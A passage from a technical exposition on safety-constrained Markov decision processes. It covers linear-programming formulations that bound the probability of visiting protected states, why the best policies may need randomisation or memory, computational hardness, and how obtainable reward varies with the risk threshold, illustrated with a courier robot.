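**From a policy to counts.** The model must have a path from every state to a target, so any stationary policy can be adjusted to have a positive chance of reaching a target from every state, without lowering any of the target probabilities. Let P be the matrix of one-step probabilities between non-target states under the adjusted policy. The chance of still being outside the targets shrinks geometrically to 0, so the series I + P + P² + … has a finite sum, (I − P)⁻¹. This matrix gives the expected number of times the agent is in each state. Multiplying by the action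 probabilities gives the counts, which satisfy the flow equations because arrivals equal departures. A run enters a target state for the first time at most once, so the flow into that state is the probability of reaching it.

Normalising a solution of the equations gives a policy, but the policy's true counts might differ from the solution. Etessami and colleagues show that the two agree on the states from which some of the flow reaches a target. No flow enters this group from outside, because any state that sent flow into the group would belong to it. Inside the group, the solution's total counts z satisfy z = α + zP, where z and α are row vectors. I − P is again invertible, so this equation has only one solution. The true counts satisfy it too, so the two sets of counts are equal, and so are the flows into the targets.

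The solution may also contain flow that circulates outside this group and never reaches a target. For the probabilities, such flow makes no difference.

**From arbitrary policies to stationary ones.** The flow equations are linear, so the combinations of probabilities that stationary policies can achieve form a convex set. Suppose a history-dependent policy achieved a combination r outside this set. A hyperplane would then separate r from the set, giving non-negative weights w₁, …, wₖ for which the weighted sum of the probabilities is higher at r than for any stationary policy. Suppose also that the agent receives a reward of wᵢ when it first enters target set i. Its expected reward is this weighted sum, so maximising the sum is a single-objective planning problem. It is a classical result that some stationary deterministic policy is optimal for such a problem. Therefore r cannot have a higher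 sum than every stationary policy, and no such r exists.

Every requirement in the theorem has the form "at least", but the designer wants a visit probability of at most λ. If every run ends, either form can be rewritten as the other. For example, ending in the records room with probability at most 0.05 is the same as ending somewhere else with probability at least 0.95.

The theorem also covers only probabilities, not rewards. The courier's rewards for arriving still fit, because we can split the goal into two targets, one for each route, and weight the probabilities of reaching them by 6 and 10. Later work extended the linear program to expected total reward in general. *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker, 2012) builds on that work and assumes that no policy meeting the probability requirements can collect infinite reward.

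### Loops in which the agent can stay forever

If we add up the flow equations of all the states, the internal flows cancel and the total flow into the ending states is 1. The program therefore covers only policies whose runs are certain to end. A courier that goes back and forth between the start and the corridor forever uses "short" and "back" infinitely often, so no finite solution describes it. With all other counts at 0, the start equation would require y(short) − y(back) = 1, while the corridor equation would require y(short) − y(back) = 0.

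*Multi-objective Optimization of Long-run Average and Total Rewards* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2020) gives the standard definition of such loops, which are called end components. An end component is a set of states, with some of their actions, such that an agent using only those actions cannot leave the set and can get from any state in it to any other. The start state with the action "short" and the corridor state with the action "back" form an end component.

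Leaving out the endless policies does no harm in the courier's building, where each lap has a cost of 1. But if going back had zero cost, the building had no "stop" action, and λ were 0.005, the program would have no solution. Every policy that eventually ends would have at least a 0.01 chance of ending in the records room. The designer would conclude that no policy can meet the threshold, although a robot that goes back and forth forever never enters the records room.

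Discounting would make every count finite, as Etessami and colleagues note, but the safety row would then no longer bound the visit probability.

**Adding a stop action.** In the example, adding a free "stop" action at the start is enough. The program then has the solution y(long) = y(stop) = 1/2, with a visit probability of exactly 0.005. In the real building, "stop" means going back and forth forever. A robot that chooses it must remember that choice so that it doesn't choose again when it returns to the start.

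Etessami and colleagues use this repair for much more general requirements, such as "every request eventually receives a response". They find the states from which the agent can satisfy a given group of requirements with certainty from then on, and in each one they add an action that leads to a new absorbing state for that group. To limit visits to B, the modeller would add such an action in every state from which the agent can avoid B forever. The action's reward has to match the reward the agent would receive by staying. If each lap of the building really has a reward of −1, a "stop" action with a reward of 0 makes the model overstate the reward the agent can achieve.

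**Removing useless states.** Dead ends cause a different error. Suppose "long" sometimes leaves the robot stuck in a storage cupboard, where it can only wait. The cupboard's flow equation is

y(wait) − y(wait) − (flow in from outside) = 0,

so the flow in must be 0. The equation rules out "long" altogether, however small the chance of getting stuck, even though a stuck robot is harmless.

This is why Etessami and colleagues require every state to have a path to a target. A graph search finds the states that have none, and the modeller removes them and their equations. Transitions into the removed states keep their probability but now lead to an implicit dead state. This state has no equation, so flow that enters it disappears. For the safety bound, a run that gets stuck there counts as safe.

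**False reward.** In the proof, flow that circulated without reaching a target was harmless because only probabilities mattered. When the objective includes reward, it can ruin the answer. Suppose another wing of the building has a lift that earns 1 for every ride, and the robot has no way into that wing. The flow equations for its two floors are

y(up) − y(down) = 0,

y(down) − y(up) = 0.

Any common value c satisfies these constraints and adds 2c to the objective, so the program has no finite optimum, even though the robot can never take a ride.

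Deleting every state that the agent cannot reach from the start removes this loop, but not every loop of this kind. If the lift is behind the records room and λ = 0, a path to the lift exists but no permitted policy can take it, so the false reward remains.

If the agent can reach the loop, however, it really can collect infinite reward. Quatmann and Katoen assume that every objective has a finite maximum, and they note that single-objective model checking can test this in advance. *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs (Technical Report)* (2019) handles models that violate this assumption. It eliminates the end components in which the agent can collect positive reward, uses the resulting model to compute sufficiently large finite bounds, and adds constraints that detect whether a policy collects infinite reward.

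### The two-vector program

Instead of removing the loops, the modeller can describe them. Omidi and colleagues and Ávila and Junca both use a program that goes back to Hordijk and Kallenberg and has two unknowns for each state and action. The unknown z(s, a) is the long-run fraction of time that the agent spends taking action a in state s. The unknown y(s, a) describes how probability moves from the starting state to the places where the agent ends up. Both are non-negative, and every state has two equations:

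Σₐ z(s, a) − Σ P(s | s′, a′) z(s′, a′) = 0,

Σₐ z(s, a) + Σₐ y(s, a) − Σ P(s | s′, a′) y(s′, a′) = α(s).

The first equation holds because, in the long run, the agent enters each state as often as it leaves it. The second links this long-run behaviour to where the agent starts. Of the probability that starts in a state or arrives there, y is the part that moves on and z is the part that settles there.

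If we add up the second equation over all states, the y terms cancel and the z terms sum to 1. Omidi and colleagues use this to show that z is bounded even when the agent can loop forever. The same equation also rules out false reward, because no y can flow into a wing the robot cannot reach, and so no z can settle there.

The safety bound is again one extra row. If the protected states are absorbing, the long-run fraction of time in them equals the visit probability, so the row is

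Σ z(s, a) ≤ λ, summed over the protected states.

In Ávila and Junca's flagged model, the sum is over the states flagged 1. Omidi and colleagues write the same condition as a lower limit on the time spent outside the protected set.

The program can now handle the courier that had no "stop" action and a free way back. Going back and forth forever corresponds to z(short) = z(back) = 1/2. The second pair of equations then requires y(short) − y(back) = 1/2, which holds for y(short) = 1/2 and y(back) = 0. Half the probability settles at the start, and the other half moves to the corridor and settles there. The courier spends none of its time in the records room, so the program is feasible for any λ.

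When every run ends, y contains the same counts as before and z shows where the runs end. In the original example with λ = 0.05, y(long) is 5/9, and y(short) and y(push on) are both 4/9. If we again split the goal by route, z is 0.55 for arrivals by "long", 0.40 for arrivals through the corridor and 0.05 for the records room. The reward is 6 × 0.55 + 10 × 0.40 = 7.30.

This works only because the robot receives its reward on arrival, so the modeller can attach it to the absorbing state as a per-step reward. The objective cannot capture the penalty for going back, because a penalty incurred only a few times in an endless run has a long-run average of 0. A designer who cares about penalties along the way therefore still needs the single-vector program and its repairs.

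Omidi and colleagues prove that the two-vector program has a solution exactly when some policy meets the safety level. With a single starting state, this condition is m(s₀) ≤ λ. With a random start, the average of m over the starting states must be at most λ, so some starting states may have a minimum visit probability above λ.

Extracting a policy from the solution is harder with two vectors, y and z. Ávila and Junca normalise z in the states where it is positive and y in the others. Omidi and colleagues show that the resulting stationary policy can fall short of the program's optimum when the safety constraint holds with equality. They use the same solution to build a lottery policy that attains the optimum.

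### Size and running time

The single-vector program has one unknown for each state-action pair, one equation for each state, and the safety row. The two-vector program doubles the unknowns and the equations. Etessami and colleagues conclude that a computer can decide whether any policy meets the requirements, and construct one if it exists, in time polynomial in the size of the model.

Deadlines, like visited flags, enlarge the model. A deadline of N steps requires a step counter in the state, which can multiply the number of states by N. Forejt and colleagues describe this as generally impractical.

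The polynomial-time guarantee has also been of limited use in practice. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (2013) calls it "not particularly comforting", because the linear-programming algorithms that had the guarantee were impractical for most MDPs, while simplex-based ones seemed prone to bad worst-case running times. *Value Iteration for Long-run Average Reward in Markov Decision Processes* (2017) still describes linear programming as quite slow and unable to scale to larger models.

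Current solvers can still handle fairly large models. Omidi and colleagues solved the bounded program on a laptop for a ship crossing a river, with about 5,000 grid positions and 41 steering angles. For the pendulum, they computed the highest achievable probability of staying within the limits by solving a related linear program that has no separate safety constraint. That model had about 3.3 million state-action pairs, and they used a 32-core workstation with 256 GB of memory. They leave larger models to future work.

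For larger models, verification tools usually use value iteration, which repeatedly updates one number per state instead of solving all the equations at once. Value iteration cannot enforce the safety constraint directly, so Forejt and colleagues solve a series of unconstrained problems, each maximising a different weighted sum of the objectives, and combine the answers. On their benchmarks, this was up to 150 times faster than linear programming and could handle models more than ten times as large. Quatmann and Katoen extended the method to long-run averages, where it outperformed MultiGain, a tool based on linear programming.

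## Why the best policy may need chance or memory

For the courier with λ = 0.05, the linear program's best policy takes the short route with probability 4/9 and the long one otherwise, earning 7.30. Without chance, the robot can earn at most 5.94, by always taking the long route, because always pushing on would break the bound. Memory would not help here. The robot can go back and forth before it commits, but the outcomes of "short" and "back" are certain, so its history contains nothing useful.

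### Why a binding threshold calls for chance

Each policy can be plotted as a point on a graph, with visit probability on the horizontal axis and expected reward on the vertical axis. Always going long is the point (0.01, 5.94), and always pushing on is (0.1, 9). If the robot picks one of these two policies at random at the start, its visit probability and expected reward are both averages of the two policies' values, weighted by the chance of picking each policy. Its point therefore lies on the straight line between them. At a visit probability of 0.05, the expected reward on that line is 7.30.

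An MDP has finitely many stationary deterministic policies, so a threshold chosen independently of their visit probabilities will rarely equal one of them. The best such policy that meets the threshold therefore usually has a visit probability below it. Randomly mixing in a riskier policy with higher reward raises the expected reward and can bring the visit probability up to the threshold. If the most rewarding policy already meets the threshold, randomizing cannot improve on it.

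When every run ends, the robot needs a random choice in at most one state, and only between two actions. This is because the linear program always has an optimal solution at a corner of the feasible region, where there are no more positive counts than rows. Each state the robot visits has one row and needs at least one positive count, for the action the robot takes there. The safety bound adds one row, which allows one more positive count and so a second action in one state. The courier makes its random choice at the start. Each further bound, say on a second protected room, can add one more random choice.

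*Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* (Main and Randour, 2025) proves a much more general result. If an agent has several payoffs, each with a finite expectation under every policy, it can produce any achievable combination of expected payoffs by choosing at random, once at the start, among finitely many deterministic policies that may use memory. With d payoffs, d + 1 policies are enough. The bounded problem has two payoffs, reward and visits, but two policies are enough because the expected payoffs of its best policies lie on the edge of the achievable set.

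Main and Randour conclude that in many such problems chance is useful only for balancing one payoff against another. Their example is a commuter who can cycle or wait for a train during a strike. No deterministic policy gets the commuter to work within 40 time units with probability above 0.9 and keeps the average journey time below 27. Choosing at random between always waiting for the train and trying the train twice before cycling does both.

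### Why a toss at every visit can fail

In the courier's building, drawing lots once has the same effect as tossing a weighted coin whenever the robot is at the start, because under the best policy it is there only once. The difference can be very large when the agent can return to the same state many times.

Omidi and colleagues show this with three states: a start, an absorbing goal and an absorbing protected state. At the start, the agent can either wait, which changes nothing, or try to reach the goal. For one value of the example's parameter, each try reaches the goal with probability 0.08, enters the protected state with probability 0.02, and otherwise leaves the agent at the start. The required safety level is 0.84, so λ = 0.16.

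Suppose the agent tries with probability p at every step. In each step it reaches the goal with probability 0.08p and the protected state with probability 0.02p. If p is above 0, one of the two must happen eventually, and the chance that it is the protected state is

0.02p / (0.08p + 0.02p) = 0.2.

The p cancels, so the visit probability is 0.2 for any p above 0, which exceeds the threshold. An agent with p = 0.001 just takes longer to get there. The only stationary policy that meets the threshold has p = 0, and it never reaches the goal.

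A lottery policy does far better. The agent makes a single random choice, either to try at every step (with probability 0.8) or to wait forever (with probability 0.2), and keeps to it. It visits a protected state with probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, exactly the threshold, and reaches the goal with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

| Policy | Visit probability | Probability of reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|
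| Always wait | 0 | 0 |
| Try with the same probability p > 0 at every step | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Try up to 15 times, then wait forever | 0.159 | 0.635 |
| Draw once between always trying and always waiting | 0.16 | 0.64 |

The stationary policy cannot give up for good. It can wait at one step, but it decides again at the next, so over an endless run it will try as often as it takes. The policy in the table's third row uses a counter and no randomness, and it comes within 0.005 of the lottery. A sixteenth try would raise the counter policy's visit probability to 0.163, which is over the limit.

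The agent can also use the time instead of remembering the draw. Omidi and colleagues point out that some policy depending only on the time and the current state gives the same probabilities as the lottery. Here the agent tries with probability 0.8 at first, 0.58 after ten steps and 0.02 after fifty. Each number is the probability that an agent still in the starting state drew "always try", which falls as the agents that drew it leave.

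The best policy's probability of reaching the goal can exceed the best stationary policy's by an amount arbitrarily close to 1. Let β be the probability that an agent which keeps trying ends in the protected state, and let the bound on visiting that state be λ = β(1 − β). Every stationary policy that ever tries has visit probability β, which exceeds the bound. A policy that chooses at random at the start, always trying with probability 1 − β and never trying otherwise, meets the bound exactly and reaches the goal with probability (1 − β)². With β = 0.005 that probability is about 0.99, while a stationary policy that meets the bound never tries and so has probability 0.

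The theorem describes a worst case that is sensitive to the exact threshold. The stationary policy misses the threshold by β², which is 0.000025 when β = 0.005. If a designer raised λ from 0.004975 to 0.005, the stationary policy would be allowed and would reach the goal with probability 0.995. In less contrived models the loss is smaller. In the paper's simulation of a ship crossing a river, the lottery policy improved on the stationary one built from the same solution by at most 16%.

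Long-run averages have the same problem. Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-run Average Objectives*, use a model with two places and a one-way move from one to the other. If a stationary policy gives the agent any chance of moving, the agent will eventually move, so in the long run it spends all its time in a single place. To average half the time in each, the agent has to toss a coin once and remember the result. No stationary policy can approximate this split, which refuted an earlier published claim that stationary randomised policies could approximate every achievable combination of such averages.

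### Two policies and one switch

To turn a solution of the two-vector linear program into a policy that attains its optimum, Omidi and colleagues adapt a construction by Krass and Vrieze. In that program z(s, a) describes the agent's long-run behaviour and y(s, a) how it gets there. Write z(s) and y(s) for the totals over actions. The agent carries a marker that starts at 0, and at each step it does the following:

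1. If the marker is 0, it changes it to 1 with probability z(s) / (z(s) + y(s)), or leaves it alone if z(s) = 0. Once the marker is 1 it stays at 1.
2. If the marker is still 0, the agent picks an action in proportion to y(s, a), and if it is 1, in proportion to z(s, a). Where the relevant total is 0, it uses the other vector.

In the three-state example, the program's solution has y(try) = 8 and z(wait) = 0.2 at the start. Before each step, the agent therefore gives up for good with probability 0.2 / 8.2 = 1/41 and otherwise tries. The chance that it tries and the run ends in that step is 40/41 × 0.1 = 4/41. One run in five therefore ends with the agent giving up, as with the single draw, and the other probabilities also agree.

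Ávila and Junca's stationary policy, which uses z wherever it is positive, makes the agent wait forever in this example. Omidi and colleagues show that this rule is still optimal when the safety constraint does not bind. In a six-state example where it does bind, with a required safety level of 0.85, the rule's policy is safe with probability 0.957 and reaches the goal with probability 0.383. A riskier policy reaches the goal with probability 0.591 but is safe only with probability 0.813. An agent that starts with the riskier policy and later switches to the other is safe with probability exactly 0.85 and reaches the goal with probability 0.537. Choosing one of the two policies at random at the start, with probability 0.74 for the riskier one, would give the same figures.

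One switch is also enough with many objectives. Brázdil and colleagues prove that for any number of expected long-run averages, the agent needs only two modes, which it can track with one bit of memory. In the first mode, it travels to a part of the model where it will settle. After a random switch to the second, it stays in that part and takes each action with the right frequency.

### Why the 2008 theorem still holds

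All this is consistent with the theorem of Etessami and colleagues. They proved that a stationary randomised policy can do whatever a history-dependent one can when the requirements are lower bounds on the probabilities of reaching absorbing targets. "Never visit the protected state" is not such a requirement, because an agent can satisfy it by waiting at the start forever, without reaching any target.

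Adding a stop action at the start, the repair used earlier for the linear program, lets the designer state the bound as a lower limit. The agent must then reach the goal with probability at least 0.64, and reach either the goal or the stopped state with probability at least 0.84. A stationary policy now meets both requirements by stopping with probability 1/41 at each step and trying otherwise. This is the earlier policy with the stopped state replacing the marker, so the modeller has only moved the memory from the policy into the model.

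The 2008 paper contains an example in which an agent needs both chance and memory. The agent must have a positive chance of visiting one state infinitely often and a positive chance of visiting another infinitely often, but once it leaves the first state for the second, it can never return. A stationary policy that sometimes leaves the first state is certain to leave eventually. The agent can instead toss a coin on its first visit to decide whether to leave and, if it stays, never toss the coin again.

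### When reward fades and risk does not

Discounting is another reason the best policy may need memory, even if every run ends. The bounded problem discounts reward but not visits, so the same action in the same state can be worth the risk early in a run but not later.

In the opening example of the courier at the junction, with γ = 1/2 and λ = 0.4, taking the shortcut at any attempt adds 0.25 to the visit probability compared with taking the detour from then on. It adds 0.071 to the discounted reward at the first attempt, and this gain halves with each further attempt. The best policy therefore takes all its extra risk at the first attempt, choosing the shortcut with probability 0.6 then and the detour ever after. This gives a visit probability of 0.4 and a reward of 0.471. A stationary policy has to spread the risk over all attempts. The best one takes the shortcut with probability 0.375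 each time and earns 0.462. Taking the detour first and the shortcut afterwards also gives a visit probability of exactly 0.4, but it earns only 0.45 because it takes the extra risk later, when the shortcut adds less reward.

For this kind of problem, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues put the memory into the state as a safety level, which bounds the visit probability from the current point onwards. They prove that the enlarged model has an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic. They also prove that this policy solves the original problem if the minimum visit probabilities are exact and the threshold is achievable. A deterministic policy in the enlarged model can still randomize between ordinary actions, because a single enlarged action can be a fixed mixture of two ordinary ones. The courier starts at the junction with a level of 0.4 and uses the 0.6 mixture. If it comes back,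 its level is 0.25, the lowest possible there, so it must take the detour.

### When there is no best policy

The same mismatch has a stranger effect when the designer requires the agent to reach something instead of avoiding it. Savas, Verginis and colleagues (2021), in *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints*, look for the cheapest policy among those with the highest probability of reaching a target. In their example an agent can wait for free or move to the target at a cost of 1. If it moves with probability q at each step, it is certain to arrive in the end, and its expected discounted cost is

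q / (1 − γ(1 − q)).

With γ = 0.9, the cost is 0.53 for q = 0.1, 0.092 for q = 0.01 and 0.0099 for q = 0.001. The cost can be made arbitrarily close to 0, but it is exactly 0 only if the agent never moves, and then the agent never arrives. So for every policy that meets the requirement, another policy that also meets it has a lower cost because it delays the move longer.

Penalizing waiting does not always remove the incentive to delay. If each step of waiting carries a penalty of 0.1, waiting forever has a total discounted penalty of 0.1 / (1 − γ). This is less than 1 when γ is below 0.9, so the agent still does better by delaying.

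A bound on visits does not cause this problem when reward is discounted. If a policy's probability of ever visiting a protected state exceeds λ, then its probability of doing so within some finite number of steps also exceeds λ. A sequence of permitted policies therefore cannot approach a forbidden one, and some permitted policy attains the best reward. When the agent is required to reach a target, permitted policies can approach a forbidden one. Each of the policies above meets the requirement, but they approach "never move", which does not. A designer who bounds visits and also requires eventual delivery can therefore face the same problem.

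Savas and colleagues show that a stationary policy can always come within any chosen margin of the lowest cost. They first delete every action that would reduce the chance of reaching the target, then find a lowest-cost policy in the reduced model, and then give each unused action a small probability so that the agent cannot put off reaching the target forever. An optimal policy exists exactly when some lowest-cost policy in the reduced model already reaches the target with the highest probability, and a computer can check this condition efficiently. Where no optimal policy exists, the near-optimal ones may be of little practical use. For example, the policy with a cost of 0.0099 makes the agent wait 999 steps on average before it moves.

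### Doing without chance

Some users will not accept a randomised policy. *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs* (Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues, 2019) gives several reasons. Random choices make a system's behaviour harder to reproduce, and so harder to debug. In medicine, randomised policies often meet strong disapproval. In product design, every unit should have the same design rather than one chosen at random.

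But finding the best policy that doesn't use chance is much harder. Delgrange and colleagues prove that deciding whether a stationary deterministic policy can meet two requirements at once is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Their proof uses the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up to exactly a given total.

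In a version of the courier example, the robot receives one of several jobs at random each morning. For each job it can go through the records room and earn 1, or stay out and earn 0. If the jobs have probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 and the threshold λ is 0.5, a deterministic policy has to pick a set of jobs whose probabilities add up to at most 0.5, so it can earn at most 0.4. A randomised policy can earn 0.5 by going through the room every time it gets the 0.4 job and one third of the times it gets the first 0.3 job. With three jobs there are eight sets to compare, but with thirty there are more than a billion, and deciding whether the probabilities in any set add up to exactly λ is the subset-sum problem.

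Savas and colleagues prove the same hardness using the reward for delay. They turn a network of one-way roads into an MDP where only the step into the destination has a cost, and set the cost limit so that the agent meets it only by arriving late enough. A stationary deterministic agent that returns to a place repeats the same loop forever and never arrives, so it arrives latest by first passing through every other place exactly once. Deciding whether such a route exists is the Hamiltonian path problem, which is also NP-complete.

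In practice one can add yes-or-no variables to the linear program and use a solver for mixed-integer programs. For each state and action let x(s, a) be 0 or 1, and require

Σₐ x(s, a) = 1 for every state s,

y(s, a) ≤ V x(s, a) for every s and a,

where V is at least as large as any count a permitted policy can have. The solver must choose one action in each state, and only that action can have a positive count. For the courier at λ = 0.05, the optimum falls from 7.30 to 5.94.

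The extra variables also make it possible to combine discounted reward with an undiscounted bound. Savas and colleagues use one discounted and one undiscounted set of counts, and link both to the same yes-or-no choices so that they describe the same policy. Finding the smallest safe value of V is NP-hard in general, and for models with random moves they set V to a large multiple of the number of states.

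The method can still be useful even though the problem is hard in the worst case. In Delgrange and colleagues' experiments, the models often had more than 10 to the power 10,000 stationary deterministic policies, too many to list, yet their program approximated the best trade-offs for models with tens of thousands of states. They also gave the policy a limited memory by making a copy of each state for every value of the memory. In the three-state example, a counter with room for fifteen tries is enough to come close to the lottery. Memory can replace chance only if the model is random enough, and the exact optimum may need an arbitrarily large memory.

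### Drawing lots over a sensitive visit

A designer who truly accepts a visit probability of 0.05 has a reason to use the lottery, because it meets that threshold and earns 1.36 more per delivery than the best policy without chance. The courier's runs were already uncertain, since even the long route sometimes ends in the records room. Making a single draw at the start and logging it also answers much of the complaint about debugging, because an engineer can repeat the run with the same draw.

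The objection is that the robot's visit probability is 0.05 only before it draws. After the draw, the probability is 0.01 if the robot takes the long route and 0.1, twice the threshold, if it takes the short one. Bad luck can raise the risk partway through a run under any policy, but here the robot's own draw raises it, and the draw has nothing to do with the delivery. If the files in the records room belong to the customer whose parcel the robot is carrying, some customers face ten times the risk of others.

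Whether this matters depends on whose risk the threshold is meant to limit. Brázdil and colleagues give the example of a file server that gives a user a 20% chance of 2,000 kB per second and an 80% chance of 20. The average of 416 is a sensible figure for the operator, but no user gets that speed. Similarly, a company that makes 900 deliveries can expect 45 entries into the records room under the lottery and 9 if every robot goes long, and it may care only about that total. Such a company can replace the lottery with a fixed rota that sends four deliveries in every nine by the short route, which gives the same expected total. But under the rota, some deliveries clearly have a visit probability of 0.1, and a designer who would reject the rota for that reason should be uneasy about the lottery too.

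In the three-state example, the lottery keeps the average visit probability down by abandoning one mission in five before it starts, but every mission that goes ahead has a visit probability of 0.2. The agent that counts to fifteen starts every mission with a visit probability of 0.159. Its chance of reaching the goal is less than 0.005 lower, so the lottery has little advantage here. The courier has no such substitute, and it loses almost a fifth of its reward if it doesn't use a lottery.

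## How obtainable reward changes with the threshold

With λ = 0.05 the courier can earn 7.30 per run. A designer who has not yet settled on 0.05 will want to know what the robot could earn at 0.02 or at 0.1, and for that it helps to have the whole trade-off curve. Write V(λ) for the highest expected reward of any policy whose visit probability is at most λ. In the courier's building, three policies determine V:

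| Policy | Visit probability | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always stop | 0 | 0 |
| Always long | 0.01 | 5.94 |
| Always short, then push on | 0.10 | 9 |

Joining these points with straight lines gives

V(λ) = 594λ for λ between 0 and 0.01,

V(λ) = 5.6 + 34λ for λ between 0.01 and 0.1,

V(λ) = 9 for λ above 0.1.

Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.01 increases the obtainable reward by 5.94, because the robot can then make deliveries by the long route instead of staying put. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.02 adds only 0.34. Raising it above 0.1 adds nothing, since the robot already uses its most rewarding policy.

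### Why every curve looks like this

For total reward in a finite MDP, the curve starts at the minimum visit probability, rises in straight segments that get progressively less steep, and ends flat. Each of these properties has a short proof.

V(λ) is undefined for λ below m(s₀), because no policy has a lower visit probability. For the courier, this minimum is 0 because it can stop immediately. In the opening example with the detour and the shortcut, the curve for obtainable discounted reward starts at 0.43 when λ = 0.25, rises linearly to 0.5 at λ = 0.5, and then stays constant.

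Raising λ never lowers the maximum obtainable reward, because it only adds policies to choose from. Tercan and Ozay, in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, use the same fact for problems with several constraints.

Lotteries make the curve concave. Let π₁ be the best policy at a threshold λ₁ and π₂ the best at λ₂. If the agent draws π₁ with probability w and π₂ otherwise, its visit probability is at most wλ₁ + (1 − w)λ₂, and its expected reward is wV(λ₁) + (1 − w)V(λ₂). The best policy for that threshold does at least as well, so

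V( wλ₁ + (1 − w)λ₂ ) ≥ wV(λ₁) + (1 − w)V(λ₂).

A straight line between two points of the curve therefore never passes above it.

Without lotteries, both the proof and the result fail. A courier that may not randomise earns 0 for λ below 0.01, 5.94 for λ from 0.01 up to but not including 0.1, and 9 for λ of 0.1 or more. At λ = 0.099, it earns about 3.03 less per run than a courier that may use lotteries. The obtainable reward can also jump when the agent is limited to stationary policies, even if they randomise. In the three-state example of Omidi and colleagues, where the agent can wait or try, the best stationary policy reaches the goal with probability 0 for λ below 0.2 and with probability 0.8 for λ of 0.2 or more. With lotteries, the probability is 4λ for λ up to 0.2.

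The straight pieces come from the linear program. The number λ appears in it only once, on the right-hand side of the safety row. In the dual program λ moves into the objective, which is to minimise v + uλ, where v is the value of the starting state and u is the unknown that belongs to the safety row. The conditions on v and u do not contain λ at all. Changing λ therefore leaves the set of permitted pairs (v, u) as it was, and some corner of that set is always optimal. There are finitely many corners, and each contributes one straight line, so V(λ) is the lowest of finitely many lines. For the courier the corners are (0, 594), (5.6, 34) and (9, 0), which gives

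V(λ) = min{ 594λ, 5.6 + 34λ, 9 }.

Each of these lines is an upper bound on the whole curve. Solving the problem at one threshold therefore gives an upper bound on the reward at every other threshold, as Tercan and Ozay point out for the discounted case. For example, solving the courier's problem at λ = 0.05 gives the line 5.6 + 34λ. This line matches the curve between 0.01 and 0.1 but is too high elsewhere. At λ = 0.2 it gives 12.4, while the robot can earn at most 9.

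Finally, V is flat once λ reaches the lowest visit probability among the policies that would be best with no bound. Before that point it rises strictly. If V had the same value at two thresholds, concavity would prevent it from rising later, so it would already have reached its maximum at the lower one. Where V is rising, the best policy therefore has visit probability exactly λ. If its visit probability were lower, the policy would also be allowed at a lower threshold, and V would be flat between the two.

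In a finite model, each point on the curve has a policy that attains it exactly. *Multiobjective Preexpectation Reasoning for Probabilistic Programs* (2026) contrasts this with programs that have infinitely many states, where policies may get arbitrarily close to a point on the curve without any policy reaching it.

The guarantee of finitely many pieces depends on the reward being undiscounted. If the designer discounts reward but not visits, the curve is still concave by the lottery argument, but the single-count linear program no longer applies and the curve may have infinitely many pieces. Suppose an agent can either wait or do a job at each step. A job earns 1 and then, with probability 0.1, ends the run in a protected state. With γ = 1/2, the best way to use a limited amount of risk is to work from the first step and then switch to waiting forever. Doing one job requires λ = 0.1, two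 require 0.19 and three require 0.271. The slopes of the successive pieces are 10, 5 and 2.5, and they keep halving forever.

### What the corners mean

A stationary deterministic policy achieves each corner of the courier's curve, as in any problem where every run ends. For each corner, there is a number u for which that point alone maximises the expected reward minus u times the visit probability. Maximising this quantity is an ordinary planning problem with one objective, so some stationary deterministic policy solves it. A designer who wants to avoid randomised policies can therefore set λ at a corner without losing any reward.

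At a corner, the reward gained by allowing more risk changes abruptly. Raising λ from 0.009 to 0.01 increases the courier's obtainable reward by 0.594, while raising it from 0.01 to 0.011 increases it by only 0.034. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the slope of reward with respect to λ the constraint's shadow price, and the next section uses it that way.

Many deterministic policies are not corners. Suppose the building had a third route, with a visit probability of 0.05 and a reward of 7. A designer who allowed only deterministic policies would choose it for any λ from 0.05 up to 0.1. A designer who also allowed randomized policies would not, because mixing the long and short routes earns 7.30 at the same visit probability. If the third route earned 7.5 instead, it would be a new corner, splitting the segment with slope 34 into two with slopes 39 and 30.

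The curve also depends on where the agent starts. A courier that starts in the corridor loses 1 in reward by turning back, so its curve has corners at (0, −1), (0.01, 4.94) and (0.1, 9), and the second piece has slope 45 instead of 34. Tercan and Ozay stress that under constraints there may be no single policy that is best from every start, so a designer has to solve the problem again when the starting distribution changes.

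If the starting state is random, averaging the reward curves for the possible starting states gives only a lower bound on the obtainable reward. Suppose the courier is equally likely to begin at the start or in the corridor, and λ = 0.05 applies to the average risk over both. Allowing a risk of 0.05 in each case earns 7.30 and 6.74, or 7.02 on average. But extra risk raises the reward more in the corridor, so allowing 0.01 at the start and 0.09 in the corridor earns 7.24 on average with the same average risk. The limit of 0.05 then holds only on average, and runs from the corridor have nine times the risk of runs from the start.

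### A curve with six corners

Omidi and colleagues use a six-state example to show a curve with several pieces. The agent starts in state 1, 2 or 3 with almost equal probability. State 5 is the goal, state 6 is protected, and both are absorbing. In the other states, the agent can wait or make one of two moves, A or B, which have different chances of progress and harm. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, so V is the probability of reaching it.

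Their transition probabilities are enough to work out every corner by hand. In the first row's policy, the agent uses move A in state 1, which takes it to state 2, and waits in every other state. Each later row's policy differs from the one above it in one choice.

| Change of policy | Visit probability | Probability of reaching the goal | Slope of the piece up to this corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 0 | 0 | – |
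| State 2: A instead of waiting | 0.007 | 0.231 | 35 |
| State 2: B instead of A | 0.043 | 0.383 | 4.2 |
| State 3: A instead of waiting | 0.188 | 0.591 | 1.4 |
| State 3: B instead of A | 0.283 | 0.661 | 0.74 |
| State 4: A instead of waiting | 0.325 | 0.675 | 0.33 |

The agent stops waiting first where moving gains the most relative to its risk. Move A in state 2 comes first because it reaches the goal 35 times as often as it enters the protected state. State 4 comes last because an agent that leaves it is three times as likely to end in the protected state as at the goal.

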